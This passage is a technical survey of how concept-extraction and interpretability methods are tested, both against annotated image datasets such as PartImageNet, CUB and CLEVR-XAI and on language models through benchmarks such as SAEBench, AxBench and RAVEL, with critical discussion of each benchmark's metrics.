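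- Most objects had to have three to eight parts, so the stick of a maraca became a "joint" and a "handle".
- If two parts overlapped heavily, annotators marked only the larger one, so an acoustic guitar has a fingerboard but no strings.
- A flatworm has no obvious parts, so the whole animal counts as one part.

All the photographs in PartImageNet++ come from ImageNet's training set. Many widely used classifiers were trained on these photographs, so testing them on PartImageNet++ doesn't show whether a concept appears in the right place on new photographs.

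### People, faces and industrial defects

COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, has 118,287 training images and 5,000 validation images. Its annotations mark whole objects and more than 1.7 million points on people's bodies. Schwalbe describes a way to turn these points into masks for nine body parts, such as eyes, arms and ankles. These masks are estimates, because a point gives the position of an ankle but the researcher has to decide how far the ankle extends.

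An extension called COCO-Stuff adds masks for background regions such as grass and sky. These are useful when a classifier relies on the background.

CelebA's attribute labels don't include locations, but some face datasets have masks. FASSEG outlines the eyes, nose and mouth, though in only 270 pictures, and CelebAMask-HQ adds masks of facial parts to some CelebA portraits. Schwalbe reports that Lucieri and colleagues used CelebA itself to test a method for locating concepts in a network that classifies gender. The image labels could confirm which concepts were present, but not whether the method highlighted the right regions.

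The MVTec-AD images used in the ECLAD comparison have masks for defects but not for normal features. If a method finds a concept for the ordinary grain of leather, the annotations can't be used to check whether it found the right region.

### CLEVR and CLEVR-XAI

Researchers can use computer graphics to avoid disagreements about where a part of an object, such as a head, ends. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) uses 100,000 rendered pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders on a grey surface to test whether a network can answer questions such as how many metal objects there are. Each picture has three to ten objects in two sizes, two materials and eight colours. The researchers warn that a program written specially for CLEVR could do well on it and still fail in real settings, and they recommend using it together with other datasets.

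CLEVR records the objects' positions but has no masks. Arras and colleagues used the same program to make CLEVR-XAI, a new set of 10,000 pictures with masks. They rendered every scene a second time, without lights and with a unique colour for each object, so that the colours formed exact masks.

There are two reasons to avoid photographs when testing whether heat maps highlight the right object. First, a classifier may rely on the surroundings. Some classifiers fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and some report a herd of sheep in a picture of an empty green hillside. A test that expects the heat map to highlight the animal can therefore penalise a map that correctly shows what the classifier used. Second, when a picture contains several objects, a question about it determines which one matters. For the question "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", a good heat map should highlight only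 that sphere, and a different question about the same picture should change the map.

One of their two scores is relevance mass accuracy, which Holzapfel and colleagues later used for sensor data. The other, relevance rank accuracy, is the fraction of the K most relevant pixels that lie on the object, where K is the number of pixels the object covers. The two can differ considerably. For example, the sphere might cover 100 pixels, and a heat map might give 90 of them a relevance of 1, the other 10 a relevance of 0, and 10,000 pixels elsewhere a relevance of 0.01 each. The pixels off the sphere then have a total relevance of 100, so the mass accuracy is 90/190, or 0.47. Of the 100 most relevant pixels, 90 are on the sphere, so the rank accuracy is 0.90.

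The set has 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 complex questions. For the complex ones, even a perfect record of the scene doesn't determine which objects are relevant. For example, the number of objects to the left of the grey cube depends on both the cube and the objects to its left. Arras and colleagues therefore made several masks for each question, ranging from one with only the objects singled out in the question to one with every object in the picture.

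With CLEVR-XAI, researchers can be more certain than with photographs about what the network uses, because the background contains no useful information. Some doubt remains even for the simple questions, because a network might judge whether a sphere is tiny by comparing it with its neighbours, and a heat map that showed this would lose points. The results are also favourable to the methods, because Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of merging each heat map's separate values for red, green and blue, then reported whichever gave each method its best score. The benchmark tests heat maps for single answers, not concepts that recur across many pictures. Its masks would suit a test of concept extraction, but the researcher would have to decide whether the right concept for a cyan sphere is "sphere", "cyan" or both.

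### The 25 pictures in ConceptExpress

*ConceptExpress* (Hao, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses "concept extraction" for a different task. The method starts with a single picture and Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. It locates the objects in the picture and learns a new "word" for each one, so that Stable Diffusion can generate images of that object alone. The method doesn't explain a classifier, and a concept is a particular object, such as a toy robot, rather than a pattern that recurs across a dataset.

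ConceptExpress finds the objects using Stable Diffusion's self-attention maps, which record how strongly each image patch draws on every other patch. Patches of the same object tend to have similar maps, so the method groups patches whose maps are similar. It discards groups that look like background and merges neighbouring groups until the remaining ones are too different to combine.

Hao and colleagues tested this step on 25 CLEVR pictures with three to five objects each. They chose these over photographs because they wanted accurate masks and because people can disagree about what counts as a concept in a photograph. They paired the method's masks with the true ones to maximise the total IoU, then calculated three scores, including recall (the share of true objects with a match) and precision (the share of the method's masks with a match).

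| Method | Average IoU | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means, 5 clusters | 51.4% | 90.1% | 88.0% |
| FINCH, 5 clusters | 54.8% | 93.4% | 90.7% |
| ConceptExpress | 57.3% | 89.1% | 93.7% |
| MaskCut | 58.1% | 97.3% | 77.0% |

FINCH is the clustering algorithm inside ConceptExpress, and MaskCut is a general method for outlining objects. ConceptExpress has the advantage of choosing the number of concepts itself. A bad choice can substantially lower recall, which ranged from 70% to 96% for k-means with four to seven clusters.

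A pair counts as a match if the two masks share any area. A mask that touches only the edge of a sphere therefore counts as finding it, so the high recall and precision are weak evidence that the masks are in the right place. The average IoU ignores missed objects because it divides by the number of masks the method produced. A method that outlined one object perfectly and missed four would get 100%, and only its recall of 20% would show the misses.

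There were between 75 and 125 objects, so one object changes recall by about one percentage point. K-means and ConceptExpress are too close in recall to rank, and their IoU scores are too close to MaskCut's to rank them against it. An average IoU of 57% is not especially high for simple solid objects against a plain grey background. One reason may be that ConceptExpress locates objects on a coarse grid of 64 by 64 cells.

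### Datasets in recent papers

*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) still relies on PartImageNet and CUB. The method learns a dictionary of visual concepts from a large image model, without labels, and assigns every patch of a picture to exactly one concept. The researchers test the concepts against PartImageNet's masks, which they group into 40 kinds of part, and against the 15 points in CUB. They also use both datasets for a retrieval test, in which a method gets one region, such as a dog's foot, and has to find the same part in other pictures. This tests whether a concept picks out the same part on different animals, which an overlap score on a single picture can't do.

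Saralajew and colleagues also used CUB in their 2026 study of concept bottleneck models. CUB, whose photographs date from 2011, is therefore still in use, though two papers don't establish what the whole field uses. DisParQ appeared nine months after PartImageNet++ but used the smaller, older PartImageNet.

| Dataset | Size | Images | Marks | Study that used it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
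| Broden | 63,305 images | Varied photographs | Masks; image labels for scenes and textures | Bau and colleagues | Fixed vocabulary |
| Pascal-Part | 10,000 or 19,000 images | Animals, vehicles and other objects | Part masks | Bau and colleagues, within Broden | Only 20 categories |
| PartImageNet | 24,095 images | Mostly animals | Part masks | Pardyl and colleagues | Coarse parts, one object per picture |
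| PartImageNet++ | 100,000 images | All ImageNet classes | Part masks | Li and colleagues, to train classifiers | Pictures that many networks saw in training |
| CUB | 11,788 images | Birds | 15 points, a box and 312 attributes | Pardyl and colleagues | No outlines of parts |
| COCO | 123,287 images | Everyday scenes | Object masks, points on people | Schwalbe | Body-part masks are estimates |
| CelebA | 202,599 images | Portraits | 40 attributes and five points | Lucieri and colleagues | Attributes have no location |
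| CLEVR | 100,000 images | Rendered shapes | Positions and attributes | Hao and colleagues, 25 pictures with masks | Very simple scenes |
| CLEVR-XAI | 10,000 images | Rendered shapes | Object masks for each question | Arras and colleagues | Designed for heat maps |

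## What happened when concept methods were tested on annotated photographs?

*Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) used the attribute labels and body-part points on CUB's bird photographs to test post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which add a layer of named concepts to a trained network. The concepts that mattered most to a prediction were often absent from the photograph, and their heat maps usually missed the right part of the bird.

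### Existence and location

Aysel and colleagues built their test model, a supervised concept method, from a ResNet-18 that recognises CUB's 200 species. For each of 112 concepts, such as "white throat", they fitted a concept activation vector (CAV) to 100 photographs with the concept and 100 without it. Multiplying a photograph's activations by these vectors gives 112 concept values, and a single layer of weights predicts the species from those values. The model identified the species correctly in 59.1% of photographs, compared with 75.4% for the original network.

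The existence metric is the share of the most important concepts that annotators marked as present. A concept's importance is its value in the photograph multiplied by its weight for the predicted species. The top-ranked concept was present in 49.3% of the test photographs, and in 55.4% of those where the model got the species right. Among the top five concepts, 41.2% were present. For example, the top concept for an American redstart, which has a black throat, was "white throat".

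The 112 concepts form 28 groups, such as the possible wing colours. If a bird has about one concept from each group, a concept picked at random would be present about a quarter of the time. The concept that contributes most to the model's prediction is present more often than that, but still only half the time.

Negative numbers may explain part of this result. Suppose "black throat" has a value of 0.5 and a weight of 2.0, so its importance is 1.0. "White throat" might have a value of −0.8, because the model found no sign of it, and a weight of −1.5, because it counts against the species. Its importance is then 1.2, so it ranks first. The absence of a white throat is good evidence here, but the metric counts it as an error.

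When Aysel and colleagues ranked concepts by value alone, the top concept was present in 84.3% of photographs. They don't rely on this ranking because the weights also determine the prediction. The result suggests that the model detects concepts better than the 49.3% implies, but it could also be high because a few very common concepts rank at the top.

The location metric needs a heat map for each concept. The network's last activation grid has $d$ channels, and the network averages each channel over all positions before it classifies the bird. With $E_k(u)$ for channel $k$ at position $u$, and $c_{jk}$ for entry $k$ of the CAV for concept $j$, the heat map is

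$$F_j(u) = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{k=1}^{d} c_{jk} E_k(u).$$

The average of this map over all positions is the concept's value divided by $d$, so the map shows exactly how much each position contributes to the value. But a position in a deep layer can draw on most of the photograph, so the visible cause of its contribution may be elsewhere in the image. Aysel and colleagues themselves say it is debatable whether the maps capture a concept's location.

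They then took the brightest part of each map and checked whether it contained the marked point for the concept. The results for the top-ranked concept were:

| Share of the image highlighted | Point inside the highlighted region | Expected for a region placed at random |
|---|---|---|
| One twelfth | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| One quarter | 33.4% | 25% |
| One half | 59.0% | 50% |

The maps beat random placement by a small margin, but that standard is too easy. All the marked points lie on the bird, so a map that only located the bird would also beat it. If the bird fills a third of the image, a region covering a twelfth of the image and placed at random on the bird would contain a given point about a quarter of the time. This method would do worse than 13.3% only if the bird filled more than about 60% of the image.

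Other features of the test make the maps look worse than they are. CUB has no points for individual concepts, so Aysel and colleagues used the points of 12 body parts instead. For example, they used the wing's point for "solid wing", and a map that highlights only the wing tip can miss that point. They matched 89 of the 112 concepts to a part and left out the rest, such as overall size. The metric also includes top-ranked concepts that are absent from the photograph and so have no correct location.

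Some of the maps were clearly wrong. The map for "grey leg" on a white-breasted nuthatch covered the bird's whole body, and a map for "blue crown" highlighted the area around a leg.

### Features that occur together

Aysel and colleagues suggest that natural correlations are one cause. For example, hoofed animals tend to have four legs and eat grass, so a network can predict "hooves" from a picture that doesn't show any. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* by hiding parts of the picture.

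Researchers trained concept bottleneck models on CUB, COCO and synthetic scenes. Each synthetic scene has one, two, four or eight fixed locations, with a triangle or a square at each. Every location has two concepts, "is square" and "is triangle". The shapes vary independently, so a model can't infer the shape at one location from the shapes at the others.

For each concept, the researchers covered the region where it belongs and measured the average change in the concept's predicted probability. They then covered the region of an unrelated concept instead. If a model predicts tail colour from the tail, covering the tail should change the prediction a lot, and covering the head should change it little. The table gives the two changes in that order.

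| Model | Synthetic scenes | CUB | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.500 / 0.052 | 0.113 / 0.107 | 0.144 / 0.095 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.380 / 0.355 | 0.035 / 0.034 | 0.024 / 0.020 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.384 / 0.329 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.024 / 0.008 |

(A concept embedding model represents each concept by a vector instead of one number, and a probabilistic bottleneck also represents its uncertainty about that vector.)

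The standard model's results differed between synthetic scenes and real photographs. In the synthetic scenes, covering the right shape mattered almost ten times as much as covering another one. On CUB, it made almost no difference which part of the bird the researchers covered, and the COCO result fell in between. A developer who had tested only on the synthetic scenes would have concluded that the model uses the right part of the image.

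The size of the changes is hard to compare across datasets because most of CUB's concepts are absent from any one photograph, and covering the tail can't lower a "blue tail" prediction much if it is already near zero. These low predictions don't explain why covering the wrong part had as much effect as covering the right one. In one example, covering a bird's tail left the prediction of its tail colour unchanged. Raman and colleagues infer that the model predicts the colour from the head or body. Some CUB photographs may encourage this because they don't show the tail, but the model still has to predict its colour.

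When the three models are ranked by the difference between the two numbers in the table, the order is standard, probabilistic, embedding on both the synthetic scenes and COCO. The order is not the same on both when they are ranked by ratio, because the probabilistic model comes first on COCO (3.0, against 1.5 for the standard model) but a distant second on the synthetic scenes (1.2 against 9.6).

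The standard model did much worse on a harsher test with the synthetic scenes. Raman and colleagues searched for the change outside a shape's region that would most alter the model's prediction for that shape. In a seven-layer model, they could move the predicted probability by 1.0, the full range, even though the model had perfect accuracy and the other shapes contained no useful information. Shallower models did better, but the average change was at least 0.4 in every case. Ordinary photographs rarely contain such carefully chosen changes, so this result is better evidence of how easily the model can go wrong than of what it normally relies on.

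Varied training examples helped on both synthetic and real data. The researchers compared pictures with the same true value for a concept and recorded the largest difference between the model's predictions. This difference shrank on the eight-object scenes, CUB and COCO as the training set included more combinations of concepts. With half of the available combinations, it fell to 0.06 on the scenes and 0.14 on the two photograph collections.

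Raman and colleagues also derive a bound on how well a model can predict a concept from other concepts alone. Suppose there are $s$ clues, such as "has black wings", and each one predicts the target concept correctly with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. If each clue is present in at least a fraction $\beta$ of the pictures, some predictor that uses only the clues has an error of at most

$$\alpha + (1 - \beta)^s .$$

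With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.3$ and ten clues, the bound is 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08, so a model could be right about tail colour 92% of the time without using any of the tail's pixels. The second term, 0.03, is the chance that no clue is present if the clues occur independently. On real birds the clues tend to occur together, so more photographs have none, and the bound is probably too optimistic for them.

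### Backgrounds

Objects also tend to appear in particular surroundings. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, cut objects out of annotated photographs and pasted them onto other scenes. They covered more than 50 concepts and seven networks, including classifiers and object detectors.

The main method tested was Net2Vec, which fits a linear classifier to the individual cells of the activation grid. The tests also included a variant that fits a separate classifier to each photograph and averages the results. In late layers, the average IoU was 0.45 for Net2Vec and 0.48 for the variant. The table shows how much Net2Vec's IoU on four kinds of background differed from its IoU on randomly chosen backgrounds.

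| Concept | Indoors | Machinery | Field | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +8.4% | −0.3% | −1.9% | +2.1% |
| Cow | −19.1% | −17.9% | +8.8% | +0.2% |
| Red fox | −10.0% | −15.4% | +3.5% | −0.9% |
| Train | −22.8% | −32.5% | +14.8% | −4.9% |
| Street sign | −12.9% | −19.7% | +9.5% | −9.7% |

A drop of 19.1% would take an IoU of 0.45 down to 0.36. The results for cats and cows fit the idea that the classifiers use the background as a clue, since cats are often indoors and cows are often in fields. Street signs don't fit this explanation, because their results were worse on roads. Nearly every concept did badly against a background of machinery, perhaps because its dense texture makes any object harder to pick out.

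Schwalbe and colleagues' average results give little support to their warning about failing to detect animals on roads. On roads, Net2Vec's IoU fell by 0.9% for red foxes and 2.2% for African elephants, and rose slightly for cows and wild boar. The large drops for these animals occurred indoors and against machinery. These figures are averages over seven networks, so one network could still have a serious problem.

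Some of the changes may come from errors in the test. The new backgrounds have no concept masks, so if a pasted chair appears in a room that already has chairs, a method loses points for finding the others. The researchers tried to prevent this by removing backgrounds where a separate classifier ranked the pasted object among its five most likely labels. The filter is imperfect, so real plants left in the background might explain why the IoU for potted plants fell by 16.5% in botanical scenes.

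To find out where the bias came from, Schwalbe and colleagues retrained the concept classifiers on objects with random backgrounds and left the networks unchanged. The new classifiers did better on unfamiliar backgrounds and as well or nearly as well on the original photographs. One new background per training picture was enough. At least some of the bias therefore came from the photographs used to train the original classifiers. Schwalbe and colleagues treat any remaining drop in performance as a possible sign of bias in the network itself, but a cluttered scene could also be difficult for an unbiased network.

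### Changing the whole dataset

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) had already shown the effect of the examples. It used two annotated datasets to explain the same network, a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes. The datasets were ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), both part of Broden.

Researchers first predicted the network's output from each picture's concept labels and looked at which concepts had the most weight. With ADE20k, the explanation for "hockey arena" included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink, while with Pascal it consisted of "plaything" and "road". Pascal's explanation for "corn field" included a dog.

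Network Dissection gave similarly unstable results. Of 123 units that Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled with both datasets, 60 received very different names. One unit was labelled a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. When they checked a unit against the concept from the other dataset, the IoU was usually below the 0.04 threshold, which suggests that most of these units were not simply responding to both concepts.

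They also computed TCAV's concept vectors for 32 concepts. The vectors separated pictures with and without the concept well on both datasets, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 would mean the same direction. Neither vector is necessarily wrong, because several quite different directions can separate the same pictures in a space with hundreds of dimensions. A researcher therefore can't treat such a vector as the network's one direction for "box" or "ceiling".

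The researchers suspect that differences in content between the datasets cause much of this. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. They recommend using annotated images that resemble the network's training data, although few such collections exist. They had only one scene classifier to test, so the figure of 60 units in 123 may not hold for other networks. However, the later background experiments had a similar result, as new backgrounds also changed the concept vectors considerably in all seven networks.

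Ramaswamy and colleagues found another reason to doubt explanations built from annotated concepts. They trained simple classifiers to detect concepts from a network's activations, then compared their average precision with the network's average precision on its classes, adjusting for how common each concept or class was. The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For CUB, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. The network recognised "bathroom", for example, more reliably than the simple classifiers detected any of the five concepts in its explanation, including "toilet" and "shower", so it may not rely on those concepts to identify the scene.

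### Dictionaries learned without labels

The methods so far all started from labelled examples, which caused some of their errors. A method that learns concepts without labels avoids this source of error, though it can still group features that occur together. Pardyl and colleagues compared their label-free method, DisParQ, with several others on PartImageNet and CUB. All the methods used activations from the image model DINOv2 except CFM, which is an SAE for a different image model, one that was trained with text.

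The locality score is the average IoU between each annotated part in each picture and the concept whose mask overlaps it most. A part can be matched to different concepts in different pictures. For the consistency score, a single concept has to represent a part in every picture. Purity on PartImageNet measures how much of the objects' area is labeled correctly when each concept is assigned to the part it covers most often.

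Purity has a different meaning on CUB. The researchers took the ten photographs where a concept was strongest, drew a window covering about 2% of the image around the concept's peak in each, and counted how often the window contained the point for the same body part. All scores below are percentages.

| Method | Locality | Consistency | Purity, PartImageNet | Purity, CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 20.6 | 9.8 | 68.8 | 8.7 |
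| PatchSAE | 24.7 | 4.4 | 76.2 | 6.9 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 18.0 | 8.1 | 59.0 | 15.1 |
| CFM | 22.9 | 12.4 | 54.7 | 16.1 |
| PIP-Net, without labels | 30.5 | 10.2 | 68.5 | 37.3 |
| ProtoQuant, without labels | 18.1 | 7.3 | 82.1 | 24.6 |
| DisParQ | 36.4 | 16.3 | 81.5 | 54.5 |

(PIP-Net and ProtoQuant learn typical image patches, called prototypes, and use them as concepts.)

Even the best method has a low consistency score. PatchSAE's rank depends heavily on the score used: it is third of the seven methods on PartImageNet purity and last on consistency. It has 49,152 latents, compared with DisParQ's 1,024 concepts. PartImageNet treats the "head" of every four-legged animal as a single part. If one latent responds to dog heads and another to cow heads, each is pure, but neither covers the whole part. A low consistency score can therefore mean that a dictionary is more detailed than the annotations.

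The comparison favours DisParQ in some ways. Its training, unlike SAE training, rewards compact, coherent regions. DisParQ and PIP-Net, which have the two best locality scores, also used a program that sharpens the activation grid using the original picture, while the SAEs' maps came from a coarser grid. But Pardyl and colleagues chose each SAE's settings on PartImageNet by its evaluation scores, which gives the SAEs an advantage that depends on having annotations.

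The Matryoshka SAE did worse than the TopK SAE on all three PartImageNet scores but better on CUB purity. In synthetic tests, Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best in the main SynthSAEBench comparison, which didn't include TopK, while TopK did better in the tests by Korznikov and colleagues. The photograph results don't settle which synthetic test is the better guide, because the versions of the methods differ and scores based on part masks don't measure feature recovery.

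The seven methods rank differently even between two collections of real photographs, PartImageNet and CUB. The rank correlation with purity on CUB is 0.46 for locality on PartImageNet and 0.68 for consistency. Neither correlation is statistically significant with so few methods, although DisParQ ranks first on all three measures.

### Is a poor match the method's fault?

The low scores could be due to the network rather than the methods. If the network predicts tail colour from the chest, a heat map that highlights the chest is correct.

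Some of the low scores have innocent explanations like this. Aysel and colleagues compared each concept's weights with the species that have the concept, and found a cosine similarity of −0.63 for "black eye". They count this as a sign that the explanations are unreliable, but if most species have black eyes, the concept does little to tell them apart, and there is no reason to expect its weights to match the annotations.

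The reply works less well when a method names what it finds. Even if the map correctly highlights the chest, the label "white tail" is misleading when the evidence came from the chest. Raman and colleagues accept that such correlations can make concept predictions accurate. They object that the prediction then no longer shows whether the concept itself is present, and that it can fail when the correlation breaks, as with a white-chested bird that has a black tail.

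The reply also can't explain why results change when the network stays the same. Schwalbe and colleagues improved the masks by changing only the example photographs. Ramaswamy and colleagues got different names for the same units by changing only the dataset. On DINOv2's activations, locality ranged from 18.0 for the Matryoshka SAE to 36.4 for DisParQ. These differences come from the methods, their examples and the scoring. However, a closer match to the annotations doesn't prove that a method is more faithful to the network.

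The reply is most plausible for label-free methods, which aren't meant to find particular named parts. A concept that covers a dog's muzzle and front paws would score badly against PartImageNet, even though the network might use that combination. But the same reply could be used to defend a meaningless cluster, so it needs support from a separate test, such as removing the concept and measuring how the prediction changes.

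## How are concept methods tested on real language models?

Annotators can outline a dog's head in a photograph, but nobody can outline the concept "animal" in a language model's activations. No independent record exists of the directions the model uses for it, so there is no mask to compare with. Researchers instead test what they can do with the features that a method extracts:

- In probing, they use the features to predict a label, for example whether a short biography describes a nurse.
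- In steering, they change the features and observe the output, for example by strengthening a "baseball" feature and checking whether the model's next poem mentions baseball.
- In disentangling, they swap one attribute and check that the others stay fixed, for example by making a model place Paris in Japan while it still gives French as the language spoken there.

### Predicting a label

SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs by Karvonen et al., includes a probing test with 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising a profession, a news topic or a programming language. For each task, SAEBench selects the latent whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept, then fits a logistic regression to that latent alone. If the regression predicts the label well, the SAE has isolated the concept without being trained on labels for it.

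On Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, every SAE scored clearly higher than the 0.65 that raw activation values got on the same test. The SAEs' scores fell within a narrow range, so the test does little to distinguish between types of SAE.

A few raw values are a weak baseline. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) examines whether SAEs improve probing over simple baselines. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite it as finding that SAEs do worse than supervised methods such as logistic regression. An SAE computes its latents from the activations, so the latents can't add information. They could only make existing information easier to find, for instance when there are few labelled examples. Losing to logistic regression is therefore a reason not to use an SAE as a detector, but it is weaker evidence that the SAE missed the concept, because the concept might be spread across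 several latents.

A probe can also be accurate when the network hasn't learned the concept. Karvonen et al. trained probes on the full activations of another model, Pythia-1B, and the probes reached 94% accuracy. When the same network had random weights, the probes still reached 84%. An untrained network has learned no concept of a nurse, so much of a probe's accuracy can come from information in the words themselves.

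*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) uses 500 concepts taken from the machine-written labels of SAE latents. GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that express each concept. The test also includes "hard negatives", texts that use a related word in a different sense. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

SAE latents chosen by their labels scored 0.695. A much simpler method, difference in means, scored 0.942. It subtracts the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it, and uses the result as the concept's direction. When the researchers instead used the training texts to choose a latent, the SAE score rose to 0.917. Most of the gap therefore came from poor labels, because the SAEs usually had a suitable latent.

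A classifier that used only word counts, without the language model, scored 0.914. A score around 0.9 on this test is therefore weak evidence that a method has found anything inside the model.

### Swapping one attribute

Probing doesn't show whether the model uses the information, so Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, test features by intervening on them. To test a feature that supposedly represents a city's continent, they go through three steps:

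1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the feature's value.
2. Run it on "Paris is in the continent of", replace the feature's value with the one from Tokyo, and let the model continue. The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia".
3. Make the same replacement for "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French".

The cause score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute as intended. The isolation score is the share that leave the other attributes alone, averaged over those attributes. The final score is

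$$\mathrm{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\mathrm{Cause} + \mathrm{Iso}).$$

Suppose the two cities differ in every attribute. A method that copies Tokyo's entire representation of the city gets a cause score of 1 and an isolation score of 0, while a method that copies nothing gets 0 and 1. Both average 0.5, so a method that scores slightly above 0.5 does little better than copying everything or nothing.

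RAVEL covers five kinds of entity, ranging from 563 physical objects to 3,552 cities, with four to six attributes for each kind. Huang and colleagues use only facts the model gets right, and test on entities or prompts not used to train the method. On Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta, the best method was a version of distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS uses labelled examples to learn a rotation of the activations, so that swapping a few of the rotated coordinates has the intended effect.

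A perfect score may be impossible, because a model might not store two attributes separately. A city's country determines its continent, for instance, so a model that places Paris in Japan might place it in Asia too. SAEBench includes a version of RAVEL with cities and Nobel laureates, on which a supervised reference method reached 0.87.

The causal-variable track of *MIB* extends this kind of test from facts to steps in a model's reasoning. One task uses multiple-choice questions such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?" Suppose a researcher thinks the model first works out the position of the right answer and then finds its letter. A second question has its right answer in second place, but its choices are lettered P, Q, R and S. If the researcher copies the feature thought to represent position from the second question into the first, the model should answer "B" if the feature does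 represent position and "Q" if it represents the letter.

The other tasks are arithmetic, school science questions, and sentences in which the model has to work out who received something. The tasks range in size from 260 generated multiple-choice questions to about 75,000 sums. A task is informative only for models that can do it, which excludes some combinations of task and model. For example, Gemma-2-2B answers all the multiple-choice questions correctly, while GPT-2 Small gets 6% right.

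DAS, which has the advantage of training on examples of the variable it is looking for, gave the best results on this track. SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons, which is a more serious problem for SAEs than losing to DAS, because they are meant to provide better units than neurons. In SAEBench's probing test, however, SAE features clearly beat raw activation values, so a feature can be a good indicator of a concept without being a good place to change it.

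*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with non-linear components did substantially better in a later competition on the benchmark. Some variables may therefore not lie in a flat subspace, but a more flexible method can also fit accidental patterns in its training examples more easily.

### The eight tests in SAEBench

Karvonen et al. combine probing and RAVEL with six other tests:

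| Test | What the researchers do | Sign of a good SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replace activations with the SAE's reconstruction | Next-token predictions stay almost as good |
| Automated interpretability | Have a language model describe a latent and guess which texts activate it | The guesses are right |
| Sparse probing | Predict a label from one latent | High accuracy |
| Feature absorption | Check latents for words that start with a given letter | No arbitrary exceptions |
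| RAVEL | Swap one attribute | Other attributes stay fixed |
| Unlearning | Suppress latents that respond to hazardous biology texts | Only answers about biology get worse |
| Spurious correlation removal | Delete latents for a misleading cue | A biased classifier improves |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Delete latents for one class | Only the probe for that class gets worse |

The test for spurious correlations resembles the problem of the dark table in the casting factory. The researchers train a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses, so it learns to rely partly on gender. They delete the latents most closely linked to gender, usually 20 of them, and test the classifier on a balanced set. The score is

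$$\frac{A_{\text{deleted}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{biased}}},$$

where each $A$ is an accuracy. If the biased classifier gets 60%, deletion raises this to 74%, and a classifier trained directly on profession gets 95%, the score is 14/35, or 0.4.

Deleting latents is a harder test than steering with them. If an SAE spreads gender over 200 latents, strengthening one of them might still be enough to change the output, but deleting 20 would leave most of the information in place.

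The researchers trained over 200 SAEs of seven types. At the usual sparsity, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight tests. Standard SAEs were among the worst on most tests, but with more than 200 active latents they were the best at one-latent probing. Larger dictionaries generally improved reconstruction and the descriptions of latents, but for most SAE types they worsened absorption and the removal of spurious correlations, perhaps because a broad concept gets split among more latents.

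Matryoshka's lead in removing spurious correlations disappeared on the much smaller Pythia-160M. Karvonen et al. suspect this is because small models represent professions and similar concepts only weakly. A ranking of methods on one real model may therefore not hold on another. Scores also vary between runs of the same method. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines such benchmarks more generally.

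### Steering with one direction

To steer a model, Wu and colleagues add a concept's direction $w$ to the activations $h$ at every token:

$$h' = h + \alpha w .$$

They do this while the model answers everyday instructions, such as a request for a recipe. A language model then gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0. For each concept, the researchers choose the strength $\alpha$ on half of the instructions and test it on the other half.

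The table shows averages over two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

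(LoRA retrains a model by adjusting a small number of added weights. ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, learns one direction for both detection and steering.)

Prompting, which means asking the model in words to include the concept, beat every other method. How well a method detected concepts was a poor predictor of how well it steered. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAEs, and using the training texts to choose SAE latents greatly improved detection but not steering.

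In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reply that SAEs can do much better with accurate labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users add tags such as "baseball". They compared each tag with how often each latent was active in the posts, removed rare tags and any latents that had little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, the steering scores were close to AxBench's figure for LoRA, though still below prompting.

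This is good evidence that some SAE latents have the effect that their labels suggest. Performance fell only modestly even without the filter for effects on the output. The comparison with LoRA is less secure, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench, which used different concepts, and did not run LoRA on their own tags. The tags may be easier to steer towards, since prompting also did better with them. They also kept only the best matches, so their result shows what the best latents can do, while AxBench sampled from the whole list.

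### Concepts with many values

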